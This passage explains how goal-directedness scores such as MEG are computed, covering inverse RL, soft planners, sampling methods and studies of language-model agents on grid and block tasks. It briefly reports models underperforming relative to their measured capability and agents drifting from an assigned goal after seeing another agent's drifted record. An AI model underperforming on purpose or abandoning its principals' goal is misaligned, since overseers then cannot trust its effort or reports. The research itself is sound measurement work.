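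This method has the drawback of allowing any reward on any state. Suppose a system goes from one corner of an empty grid to the opposite corner in 18 moves, tossing a coin between right and up whenever both are possible. If we give each square on its route a higher value than the one before, the score approaches the maximum of 18 log 4 ≈ 25 nats. Planning with a free reward for every state would have the same problem. If we allow only simple goals, most choices of w correspond to rewards outside that set, and we need to plan again. The method also doesn't work for a fixed horizon with constant rewards, because the values for different numbers of remaining steps must all come from the same R.

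### When the environment is unknown

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. If they are not, we have to learn about the environment by acting in it, and we need to count the runs this takes as well as the computation. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies how many runs inverse reinforcement learning needs.

Finding the feasible set, which contains every reward function that makes an expert's policy optimal, provably requires a number of observations of the expert at least proportional to the number of states. This holds even if we can choose the states in which we observe the expert, and even in a linear MDP, where d known features determine the rewards and transition probabilities. If we already know the expert's policy, the number of exploratory runs needed in a linear MDP depends on d and not on the number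 of states. Being able to query a system's policy directly, instead of relying on recorded behaviour, would therefore help when computing a goal-directedness score.

Their alternative is to test given reward functions one at a time, measuring how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under each. For example, an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and soup at −1 always chooses the muffin. Under a hypothesis that swaps the values of muffin and cake, the expert's return falls short by only 0.01. Under one that values soup at 1 and the others at −1, it falls short by 2. The feasible set excludes both hypotheses without distinguishing between them.

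This shortfall isn't a goal-directedness score, because a reward of zero everywhere has a shortfall of zero for every policy. But known-utility MEG also depends on the system only through its return, so the cost of estimating the shortfall gives some idea of what MEG might need. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of exploratory runs for an error of ε is:

| Setting | Testing a few rewards | Testing all rewards |
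|---|---|---|
| Table of states | T³ · S · A/ε² | T³ · S² · A/ε² |
| Linear MDP with d features | T⁵ · d²/ε² | T⁵ · d²/ε² |

Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case for tabular MDPs. With ε close to 1, the formula for a few rewards gives about 10 million runs for CliffWorld and 4 × 10¹⁴ for the crate grid. Testing all rewards multiplies the figure for CliffWorld by 40 and the figure for the crate grid by 10⁸. The result for linear MDPs removes the dependence on S, but Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the linearity assumption is too strong for many real applications, and they did not test their algorithm experimentally.

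### States, goals and rare targets

A score can be hard to compute because the MDP has many states, because there are many candidate goals, or because the target is hard to find. A target can be hard to find because it is rare, like a goal program that turns up once in a billion samples, or because false peaks surround it, as in a search with a neural network. The following times assume a billion updates per second and leave out the training of the classifier:

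| Computation | CliffWorld, 40 steps | Three crates, 100 steps | What becomes difficult first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-utility MEG, 20 values of β | 0.0005 seconds | 27 minutes | Many states |
| Unknown-utility MEG, 1,000 fitting steps | 0.03 seconds | 22 hours | Many states with a reward table, false peaks with a neural network |
| Agent or device, one goal per state, planned separately | 0.0005 seconds | 127 years | Many goals |
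| Sampling programs until a 30-bit goal appears | 4 hours | 1,400 years | Rare goals |
| Classifier, 5,000 solved reward functions | 0.06 seconds | 2.3 days | Rare policies |

Known-utility MEG has one utility function and a single maximum, so only the number of states can make it slow. Unknown-utility MEG with a separate reward for each state also has no false maxima where the search could stop early, but the number of rewards to fit grows with the number of states. With a neural network, the search can stop at a local maximum and return too low a score even when planning is fast. Planning in CliffWorld takes a fraction of a second, but the reported score of 34.3 is at least 3.5 nats too low.

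For the agent-or-device score, planning time depends on the number of goals. Planning for the crate grid takes under three minutes with four goals. If each goal puts the agent or one particular crate on one particular square, there are 400 goals and planning takes 4.4 hours. With one goal for every state, the method needs the shortcut, and even with it, each goal has a prior weight of only 10⁻⁸. This lowers the log-likelihood of the agent explanation by up to 18.4 nats, and a short run may not provide enough evidence to offset that.

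Sampling goal programs is slow even in CliffWorld. A faster planner would reduce the time each sample takes but not the number of samples.

The classifier is used because most policies come up too rarely for counting to work, even in small MDPs where planning takes almost no compute. In the crate grid, the number of states would also be a problem, because each policy is a list of 10⁸ actions and a training set of 10,000 policies would contain 10¹² actions.

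## Planning by sampling and neural networks when states cannot be listed

Soft value iteration goes through every state, so it becomes impractical on a grid with even a few crates. We can still simulate single runs in such an environment, and a neural network can generalise from the states in those runs to others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating soft values and returns by sampling, and say that neural networks may allow their method to scale up. The largest environment in their experiments is CliffWorld, which has 40 squares, and no published MEG score appears to use a learned planner. Recent work on language model agents, such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, uses other measures that need no soft planner.

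Most techniques that could replace exact planning come from research on planning and IRL rather than on goal-directedness scores, so we have to work out how their errors affect a score.

### Returns from sampled runs

Known-utility MEG depends on the system only through its expected return u, which we can estimate by averaging the returns of n runs. The typical error of this average is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the returns.

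At the best β, a small change in β has no effect on the score, so a small error in u changes the score by β times that error. Suppose a system on the open 10-by-10 grid gets a reward of 1 for being in the opposite corner after 18 moves, and succeeds in 90 of 100 runs. The returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of u is 0.03. The best β is 16.4 and the score is 12.4 nats, with a standard error of about 0.5 nats. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the score would be about 0.05 nats.

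β is largest for nearly optimal systems, so their returns have to be the most accurate. If all 100 runs succeed, the estimated standard error is 0, but the true success rate could still be as low as 97%. The score would then be 13.6 nats instead of 14.2.

### Learning the soft values

Soft Q-learning replaces the table of soft values with a neural network. Haarnoja and colleagues published a deep version in 2017. For a fixed horizon, the network takes a state, an action and the number of steps left, and returns q, an estimate of the bracketed term in the soft recurrence. Training works as follows:

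1. Take an action in the simulator and record the reward R and the next state s′.
2. Compute the soft value of s′ as the log-sum-exp of the network's q over all actions there.
3. Add β · R to get a target.
4. Adjust the network so that its q for the original state and action moves towards the target.
5. Repeat for many states and actions.

We use a single sampled next state in place of the average over all next states, and the resulting errors average out over many samples. Algorithm 1 needs soft values for several β, so we would either train a separate network for each β or train one network that takes β as an extra input.

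Step 2 is impossible if there are infinitely many actions, such as all the angles to which a robot can turn a wheel. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network that outputs a policy, and estimate the soft value from actions drawn from that policy. Soft actor-critic (2018) is the best-known example.

The policy network must also be able to represent the soft-optimal policy. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) uses a test environment in which a point moves on a plane with four symmetrically placed goals. The best policy heads for one of the goals at random. A policy network that outputs a single bell curve over directions cannot represent this policy. If it settles on one goal and the system under test heads for another, it predicts the system badly and the score is too low. The paper's diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in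 many small steps, approached the best policy within 6,000 training steps. MEG would also need the log-probability of each action, which a diffusion policy does not directly provide.

### What a weak planner does to the score

Suppose a system always reaches the opposite corner of the 10-by-10 grid in 18 moves, but the learned planner has never found the corner. This could easily happen, since random moves get there only once in 1.4 million tries. The planner has never seen a reward, so its policy is uniform and its estimate of F(β) is 18 log 4 ≈ 25.0 for every β. We can compute the score in two ways, which agree when planning is exact:

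| Calculation | Exact planner | Planner that never found the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the system's actions, minus chance | 14.2 | 0 |
| β · u − F(β) + 18 log 4 | 14.2 | β, without limit |

The second calculation gives 30 nats at β = 30, although no score can exceed 25.0. Any error in the estimate of F(β) changes the score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Overlooked rewards make learned soft values too low, while random errors in q tend to make them too high because log-sum-exp gives more weight to the actions that the network overrates. The result is therefore no longer a lower bound on the true score.

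Using the log-probabilities directly is safer, because the network's action probabilities always add up to 1. A weak planner then usually makes a competent system look less goal-directed than it is. But the score can also be too high, because the learned policy may not be soft-optimal for any β. The mouse that always goes left has a true score of 0 for the goal of getting the cheese. If the learned planner goes left 60% of the time for no good reason, the mouse scores log 0.6 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.18. This could happen if the planner and the system learned by the same method and picked up the same biases from it.

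A large difference between the two calculations is a warning. The difference equals the total gap between the network's q and its targets, averaged over the system's runs. In the corner example, the system's runs contain the reward the planner missed, so the check reveals the problem.

### Fitting the utility function with a network

When the utility function is unknown, Algorithm 2 compares two average gradients. Both can be estimated from sampled runs, so the fit itself does not require a list of states. Deep IRL, which MacDermott and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Wulfmeier and colleagues, uses a neural network for the reward and usually leaves β at 1.

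The fit changes the reward at every step, and the planner has to adapt to each change. If it doesn't, the fitted reward can compensate for the planner's mistakes. On the 10-by-10 grid, a planner that cannot find the corner may still follow a trail of small rewards along the system's route. The fitted reward would then describe the route in detail, although "reach the corner" is a simpler explanation.

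Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the system's moves from the planner's. If the system and the planner visit state s equally often, the best classifier gives move a probability π(a | s) / (π(a | s) + m(a | s)) of being the system's, where π is the system's policy and m is the planner's. The classifier in uniform reward sampling estimates the same ratio. Adversarial IRL writes the classifier as e^f / (e^f + m), trains f, and uses it to reward the planner. Training is complete when the classifier can no longer distinguish the planner's moves from the system's.

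For MEG, f must not depend on actions, or the planner can copy any system. We would also have to compute the score separately, because adversarial training never calculates F(β).

IRL on a language model's text has the same problem. Suppose the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is the log-probability that the model gives it. With β = 1, every soft value is then log 1 = 0, and the soft-optimal policy is the language model itself. This reward gives the best possible fit without any planning or training, but the fit only measures how predictable the text is. If the reward instead depends on what the text causes, such as whether a program works, we need a planner again.

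### Sparse sampling

The formula β · u − F(β) requires the soft value only at the start of a run. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to estimate the value of one state without listing the others. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a random next state:

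1. From the current state, simulate each of the k actions C times.
2. Do the same from every resulting state, until the tree is H steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0.
4. Working back up, average the C results for each action, add the reward, and take the maximum over actions.

For MEG, we would multiply the rewards by β and replace the maximum with log-sum-exp. Kearns and colleagues analyse only the maximum, but their error argument should also apply to log-sum-exp. If no action value is off by more than a given amount, neither is the maximum or the log-sum-exp.

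The running time is on the order of (kC)ᴴ, which does not depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the depth H. In a problem with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no state is worth more than 10. The paper's formulas then guarantee a policy within 1 of the best value by using H = 79 and C ≈ 57 billion, or about 10⁸⁹⁷ simulated steps. In practice, one would use a much smaller C and give up the guarantee.

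On the grid with three crates, every move has only one possible outcome, so C = 1 is enough. When planning up to 16 moves ahead, the tree takes fewer updates than value iteration over all 10⁸ states, but at 100 moves it has about 10⁶⁰ branches.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation:

- Taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root.
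- Merging copies of the same state at the same depth keeps the tree from growing wider than the number of reachable states.
- Replacing the zeros at the bottom with estimated values allows a shallower tree.

A soft Q-network could provide these estimates. The version of sparse sampling in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) includes a term for them at the leaves of the tree, but this term is 0 by default.

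If a planning algorithm has only a simulator and must work for every MDP, its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the planning depth H. Kearns and colleagues prove this with an MDP in which an agent chooses between two branches H times and only one of the 2ᴴ endpoints has a reward. A planner that doesn't know where the reward is has to try a large share of the endpoints.

Planning can be easier in environments with more structure. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, draw one set of states for each time step and reuse it for every candidate action. They weight each sampled state by how likely the action is to lead there, divided by how likely the sampler was to draw it. With 1,000 states per step, four actions and 100 steps, this means computing about 4 × 10⁸ weights instead of building a tree. They prove that the number of samples grows only polynomially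 with the horizon if, among other conditions, the sampler's distribution overlaps enough with the outcomes of the actions. They also report better results than tree-based planners in simulated continuous control tasks with long horizons.

This condition fails on the crate grid, where each move has a single outcome and nearly all the weights would be 0. The method also uses the ordinary maximum, so Lev-Yehudi and Indelman give no guarantee for soft values.

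### SmoothCruiser

Soft values can be easier to estimate than ordinary ones. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, use this in an algorithm called SmoothCruiser. (The paper's references end in 2019, so the work is older than its date suggests.)

The maximum has a sharp corner where two actions are equally good, but log-sum-exp is smooth. Near any point, a straight line approximates it with an error proportional to the square of the distance. To estimate a soft value to within ε, we therefore only need to know the action values to within about √ε at first:

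1. Estimate the value of every action roughly, with an error of about √ε.
2. Compute the log-sum-exp and the soft-optimal action probabilities from these estimates.
3. Draw one action from these probabilities, simulate it, and estimate the value of the next state more accurately.
4. Use the result to correct the rough estimate along the straight line.

An ordinary sampling tree needs about 1/ε² samples per action at every level. SmoothCruiser needs about 1/ε at the first level, 1/√ε at the next, and so on, so the product across levels stays bounded by a power of 1/ε. Grill and colleagues prove that the total number of simulated steps is about 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, however many states there are. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many steps.

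The constants depend on the number of actions, the discount factor and β. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the shortcut applies only to errors below 0.013. For larger errors, the algorithm builds an ordinary sampling tree up to 143 levels deep. Grill and colleagues say that the number of recursive calls makes SmoothCruiser "impractical in most situations".

It is also least helpful for nearly optimal systems, which are the ones we most want to score. These systems have large β, and as β grows, log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the number of steps again grows faster than any power of 1/ε. As β falls towards 0, the number of steps drops to the order of 1/ε², because we can average random runs. The proof also assumes discounted rewards, so it would need adapting for MEG, which uses a fixed horizon without discounting.

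### Bounding the score from both sides

A sampling tree with log-sum-exp overestimates the soft value on average, because log-sum-exp curves upwards. Suppose two actions each lead to a soft value of 0 or 2 with equal probability, with no immediate reward. The correct soft value is log(2e) ≈ 1.69. The average estimate is 0.22 too high with one sample per action and 0.06 too high with four. This overestimation occurs at every level of the tree.

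This error is useful because we know its direction. If the tree covers the whole horizon and we choose β in advance, the estimated score is too low on average. Choosing the β that gives the highest score on the same samples could cancel out this downward bias, so we should choose β with one set of samples and compute the score with another.

A learned policy gives an upper bound on MEG. MEG equals T · log |A| minus the largest entropy of any policy with the same return as the system. A policy trained to match that return has at most this entropy, so T · log |A| minus its entropy is at least as high as the true score. We can estimate the policy's entropy from sampled runs, however many states there are.

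For the system that always reaches the corner, we could use a policy that chooses right or up with equal probability until it hits an edge, and then follows the edge. Its entropy is 10.2 nats, which gives an upper bound of 14.8, close to the correct value of 14.2. A poor policy gives a looser bound that is still valid, apart from sampling error. For long runs, the tree needed for the lower bound takes too much computation, so we may have only the upper bound.

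Many useful tests can still use exact answers. Before using a learned planner with five crates, we could train it with zero, one, two and three crates, where exact planning is feasible, and check whether its error grows as crates are added. For CliffWorld's optimal policy, a search over all rewards on squares should reach at least the known-utility score of 37.8.

We should train the planner several times with different random starting weights, although similar results may only mean that every run missed the same distant reward. If we keep only the best run, we should score it on new samples, because its original score may have been the highest by luck.

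### Planning with a limited search

A weak planner causes error in these methods, but people and machines often plan only a few steps ahead, so we can instead make weak planning part of the hypothesis. In *Focus*, adamShimi (2020) proposed measuring how close a system's policy is to any policy that reinforcement learning could produce for the goal, including policies learned with limited resources. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that a learner that has visited every state knows things that a real agent could not know. For example, a person who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar, bitter fruit would look less goal-directed, because the learner would already know to avoid it.

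*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a while, follows the plan it has found so far, and then searches again. In a comment on *Focus*, Xuan explains that this separates two limitations, having a poor sense of which states are promising and stopping the search too soon.

The search is a randomised version of A*, which explores states in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The agent draws a random limit on the number of states it explores, 38 on average with the settings in the main experiments. To infer the goal, their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

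1. Create a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal (ten per goal in the main tests).
2. Give each hypothesis a partial plan for its goal.
3. After each observation, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation.
4. Search further only for hypotheses whose plan has run out or no longer fits the observed state.
5. Add up the weights for each goal.

SIPS never computes a full policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with Bayesian IRL, which used value iteration for every goal with up to 250,000 updates of randomly chosen states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run, and the average computing time per observed step:

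| Environment | States | Goals | Accuracy, SIPS | Accuracy, Bayesian IRL | Seconds, SIPS | Seconds, Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | about 10⁵ | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | about 10⁵ | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 28.0 | 1,069 |

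In the server attacks, value iteration could update only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ states, so the probability of the true goal stayed at 0.05, its equal share among 20 goals. When value iteration concentrated on the states in the observed runs, its accuracy rose to 1.00, above that of SIPS. This version needs the whole run in advance, but it shows that the large difference in accuracy between SIPS and the first version came mostly from the first version's failed planning, not from SIPS having a better model of the agent.

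The model of the agent matters more when agents make mistakes. On ten runs in the maze with doors and keys, six of them inefficient or failed, the probabilities from SIPS correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people. The correlation for Bayesian IRL was 0.51, even though it was given the observed runs in advance.

SIPS assumes that a system has a goal and infers which one, so its probabilities add up to 1 even for a system that moves at random. To get a score, we could use the weights to estimate the likelihood of the run under all the goals and compare it with the likelihood under fixed reactions, as Orseau and colleagues do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not do this. With few hypotheses, the estimated log-likelihood would tend to be too low, which would make the system look less goal-directed. For example, if the estimate is half the true likelihood in half the cases and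 one and a half times the true likelihood in the rest, it is right on average, but its logarithm is 0.14 too low on average.

Later work on this approach changed the planner and extended the goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language. It goes back to using optimal plans, which it computes with A* only for the states and actions that come up during inference. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses real-time heuristic search, which improves its value estimates through a limited search at each step. Its agent chooses actions much as a soft-optimal policy does.

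*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* also uses no fixed list of goals. When someone stacks the letter "i" on the letter "n", for instance, the program proposes "pink" as the word they may be spelling, which avoids planning for every possible word. For a goal-directedness score, each proposed goal would still need the prior weight it had before anyone saw the blocks. Otherwise the program could choose a goal to fit the behaviour, as in Dennett's example of the lectern.

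## Language model agents: what has been measured instead

Language model agents act by writing text. A coding assistant, for example, writes some reasoning and a command, reads the command's output, and writes again. Its next words can depend on the whole conversation so far, so an MDP for such an agent needs one state for every possible conversation.

### States made of text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, and one command with its reasoning is usually longer than that. The state of a conversation also includes its whole history, so two different histories never lead to the same state, and a planner can't reuse values computed for one history in another. On a grid, by contrast, many routes lead to the same square, and value iteration computes that square's value only once per time step.

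*rePIRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from recorded reasoning, calls classical IRL intractable for language models for this reason. IRL needs a sum over all possible runs, which plays the same role as the soft value F. *rePIRL*'s method estimates this sum from runs of a policy it trains together with the reward, so it has the weaknesses of any learned planner.

Even with a perfect planner, researchers would still have to choose which variables the utility can depend on. In a conversation, the state includes everything the model has written, so even a utility that depends only on states can reward that exact text. A model that deterministically writes 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would therefore get the maximum score of 200 × ln 100,000 ≈ 2,303 nats, whether it wrote a working program or nonsense.

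Researchers avoid both problems by putting the model in a small environment and scoring only what happens there.

### GPT-OSS-20B on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. The prompt shows the whole grid as text but none of the earlier moves, so the state is the model's current square. The model reasons before naming one of four moves.

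The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and recorded ten runs on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path requires.

They compared the model's moves with an optimal policy found by A* search. The search estimates the remaining distance as the number of rows plus the number of columns between a square and the goal. This estimate never exceeds the true distance, so the first complete route that A* finds is a shortest one. A move is optimal if it brings the agent one step closer to the goal along a shortest route.

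Because the prompt states the goal, measuring goal-directedness here doesn't require searching a family of utility functions or choosing a prior over goals. One breadth-first search per grid, starting from the goal, would give the distance of every square, which takes about 155,000 updates in total for all 300 grids. Running the language model takes far more computation because it reasons again before every move. The researchers set its reasoning effort to "low" because on large, dense grids it otherwise failed to finish within 10,000 tokens.

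Their simplest measure is action accuracy, the share of moves in a run that are optimal, averaged over runs:

| Grid size | Accuracy (%) | Wall density | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 0 | 100.0 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 0.2 | 94.5 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 0.4 | 88.9 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 0.6 | 87.3 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
| | | 1 | 66.6 |

Accuracy also fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal, up to about 20 steps. With grid size and density held fixed, distance mattered mainly on larger grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference.

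Unlike MEG, accuracy is not measured relative to chance. A random walker picks an optimal move about half the time on an open grid, where two of the four moves are usually optimal, but only a quarter of the time in a maze without loops, where one is. To convert accuracy to MEG's scale, we can predict an optimal move with probability equal to the observed accuracy and divide the remaining probability equally among the other moves. Perfect play where two moves are optimal is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per move above chance, and 66.6% accuracy in a maze is 0.38 nats above. The model still does worse in mazes, but it is well above chance there.

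The second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the whole distribution of moves. Let P be the model's move frequencies on a square, Q the optimal policy, which divides its probability equally among the optimal moves, and M the average of P and Q. The divergence is:

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log[ P(a)/M(a) ] + ½ Σ Q(a) log[ Q(a)/M(a) ]

The divergence between P and Q is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they have no move in common. It stays finite when the model makes a mistake, whereas a single mistake would make the log-likelihood under Q minus infinity. Arghal and colleagues average the divergence over all the squares the model visited, and find that this average rises with grid size, density and distance.

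However, the divergence penalises harmless habits. If one move is optimal and the model chooses it 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.07 nats. If two moves are optimal and the model always chooses the same one, the divergence is 0.22 nats, although the model never makes a mistake. When the model has visited a square only once, its single recorded move there always looks like such a habit. These habits don't affect MEG for the stated goal, because it depends only on the return.

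### A key that opens nothing

In one variant of the task, the model has to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. In another variant, the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from games in its training data that keys are worth having.

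The 75% figure is based on few moves, because 97.2% of all moves were optimal. The paper also does not report how many non-optimal moves would go towards the key by chance.

A third variant has two equally short paths, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Action accuracy cannot detect this preference, because both paths are optimal, but MEG could if the utility depended on the key. If the model would choose each path half the time without the key, rewarding the key in the utility would improve the prediction by about 0.06 nats per run. The paper does not report how often the model took the same path on the matching grid without a key, so the even split is an assumption. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 pairs of runs.

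Measuring only the stated goal therefore does not show whether another goal explains the behaviour better. It also saves little computation on these grids, because planning for every square as a possible goal would take about 25 million updates for all 300 grids, or a fraction of a second.

### Willingness and ability

A model may miss the shortest path in a maze because it cannot find it or because it does not try hard enough. As with the mouse that has poor eyesight, accuracy and MEG cannot tell which. The ratio that Everitt and colleagues define in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* is meant to separate the two:

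GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average return on a task, R₀ is the average return of random choices, and R* is the return the model would get if it fully used its capabilities. A value above 1 means that the researchers underestimated those capabilities.

To estimate R*, they split a task into sub-tasks and test the model on each one separately. In their Information Gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. Their heights are between 5 and 10 cm, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10%. The sub-task is to estimate the height of one block. The simulation works as follows:

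1. Draw a recorded run of the full task, with its block heights and the height of the tower that the model built.
2. For each block, draw an error from the model's results on the sub-task and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that look tallest, and record their true combined height as a sample of R*.
4. Choose two blocks at random, and record their combined height as a sample of R₀.
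5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 10,000 times, and put the averages into the formula.

Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 10 cm tall, and the model measures a block nine times when that is its only task. Nine measurements make the error small enough that it would almost always choose the best pair, so R* is 18.00 cm. R₀ is 16.67 cm. If the model measures each block only once during the full task, it wrongly leaves out the 8 cm block about 17% of the time. Its towers then average 17.82 cm, so GD is 1.15/1.33, or about 0.86.

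There were three other tasks:

- In Cognitive Effort, the model divides blocks of known heights into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions turn into random ones and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
- The Combined task adds the noisy measurements to this.

The simulation takes little compute because it needs no planner. Even five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so a program can check them all.

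Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. They plot the scores but don't give the values in the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but no model clearly reached a score of 1 on Information Gathering or the Combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The ranking of the models was similar across all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

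On Plan and Execute, the measure shows a difference between models that a measure based on performance alone would have missed. No model did this task perfectly, but the two leading models scored close to 1 because they built towers about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building when that was the only task, but did no better than the others on the full task.

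Long conversations could also have lowered performance on the full task. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the sub-tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so length alone does not explain the lower performance.

The method separates willingness from ability only if models do their best on the sub-tasks, an assumption the researchers acknowledge. If the model in the example also measured only once in the sub-task, R* would drop to 17.82 cm and GD would rise to 1, so the same lack of effort would count as inability. The researchers left out runs that a model failed to finish, which may have hidden some of the least persistent behaviour.

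Unlike MEG, the ratio does not measure how much evidence for a goal the performance provides. A model that always finds the best division into two towers can have a GD of 1 with either three or five blocks. Its MEG is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats with three blocks, which allow three divisions, and ln 15 ≈ 2.7 nats with five, which allow fifteen. The ratio also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be quite consistently pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do.

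### Staying on a long task

Some newer studies measure whether agents stick to a goal, again without fitting a utility function. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to collect a given number of valid items and counts only those that an external program has verified. Success depended heavily on the controller, the software that runs the model and tracks its progress. A controller that kept a list of unfinished work succeeded on 25–50% of tasks in settings where standard controllers completed none. An agent that stops early may therefore have lost count, and its score reflects both the model and the controller.

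*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests agents that have to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but they often drifted from it when given a record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

MEG scores are also sensitive to circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Different conversations are different parts of a language model's environment, so a score from one set of conversations may not hold for another.

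Rubrics are another substitute. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that assigns levels, from 0 for purely reactive behaviour to 2 and above for systems that maintain a goal at least within a single context. The levels are easy to apply to any system, but they don't give probabilities for its actions, so we cannot compare them with chance or a rival explanation.

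### Evidence from inside the network

To find out why the model makes mistakes, Arghal and colleagues also examined its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what is on each square from the activations. The probes were right for about 70% of squares. They then computed the optimal moves on the map decoded by the probes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

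This evidence is weaker than it looks. In mazes without loops, the figure is only 37.4%. If exactly one of the three wrong moves always matched the decoded map, a model choosing among those three at random would agree with the map a third of the time. The decoded map also predicts the model's moves less accurately overall than the real grid does (82.5% against about 87%).

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When the researchers copied activations into a single layer from a run with the agent or goal in a different position, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. It always changed when they copied the activations into all layers.

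*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports more direct evidence from a task in which models write code in several steps. A small set of attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to later text) encodes the model's next action. Changing the input to these heads redirects that action. This helps show that a goal-like representation causes behaviour, but it does not measure how much of the behaviour a goal explains.

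Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, come closest to a MEG calculation. They recorded 200 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, totalling 3,194 moves, on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. The agent's position and the status of the key and door give 142 states. They fitted a value g(s) to each state, as a weighted sum of the model's activations there, so that the probability of a move is proportional to e^g(next state). The resulting policy has the same form as a soft-optimal policy, and fitting values instead of rewards avoids planning.

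The fit predicted 29.2% of held-out moves using activations from before the model's reasoning, hardly more than the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% using activations from the end of the reasoning. The same method recovered the choices of an optimal planner much more accurately.

Okcu and colleagues use these values to define the belief–action gap. A probe gives the probability of each state, and the gap is the difference in average value between the best move under those probabilities and the move the model made. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, so reasoning brought the moves closer to the fitted values. Like the shortfall in return under a given reward, the gap is not a goal-directedness score, because it is 0 whenever the values are constant.

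The study reports accuracies instead of log-likelihoods relative to chance, so it does not give a MEG score, but the environment is small enough to compute one. With 142 states and 4 actions, planning over 40 steps takes 142 × 4 × 40 ≈ 23,000 updates. A thousand fitting steps with two such passes each would take about 0.05 seconds at a billion updates per second. If each state's reward is fitted separately, overfitting to 200 runs could inflate the score by about 0.35 nats, which is small compared with the maximum of 22 nats for a run of average length.
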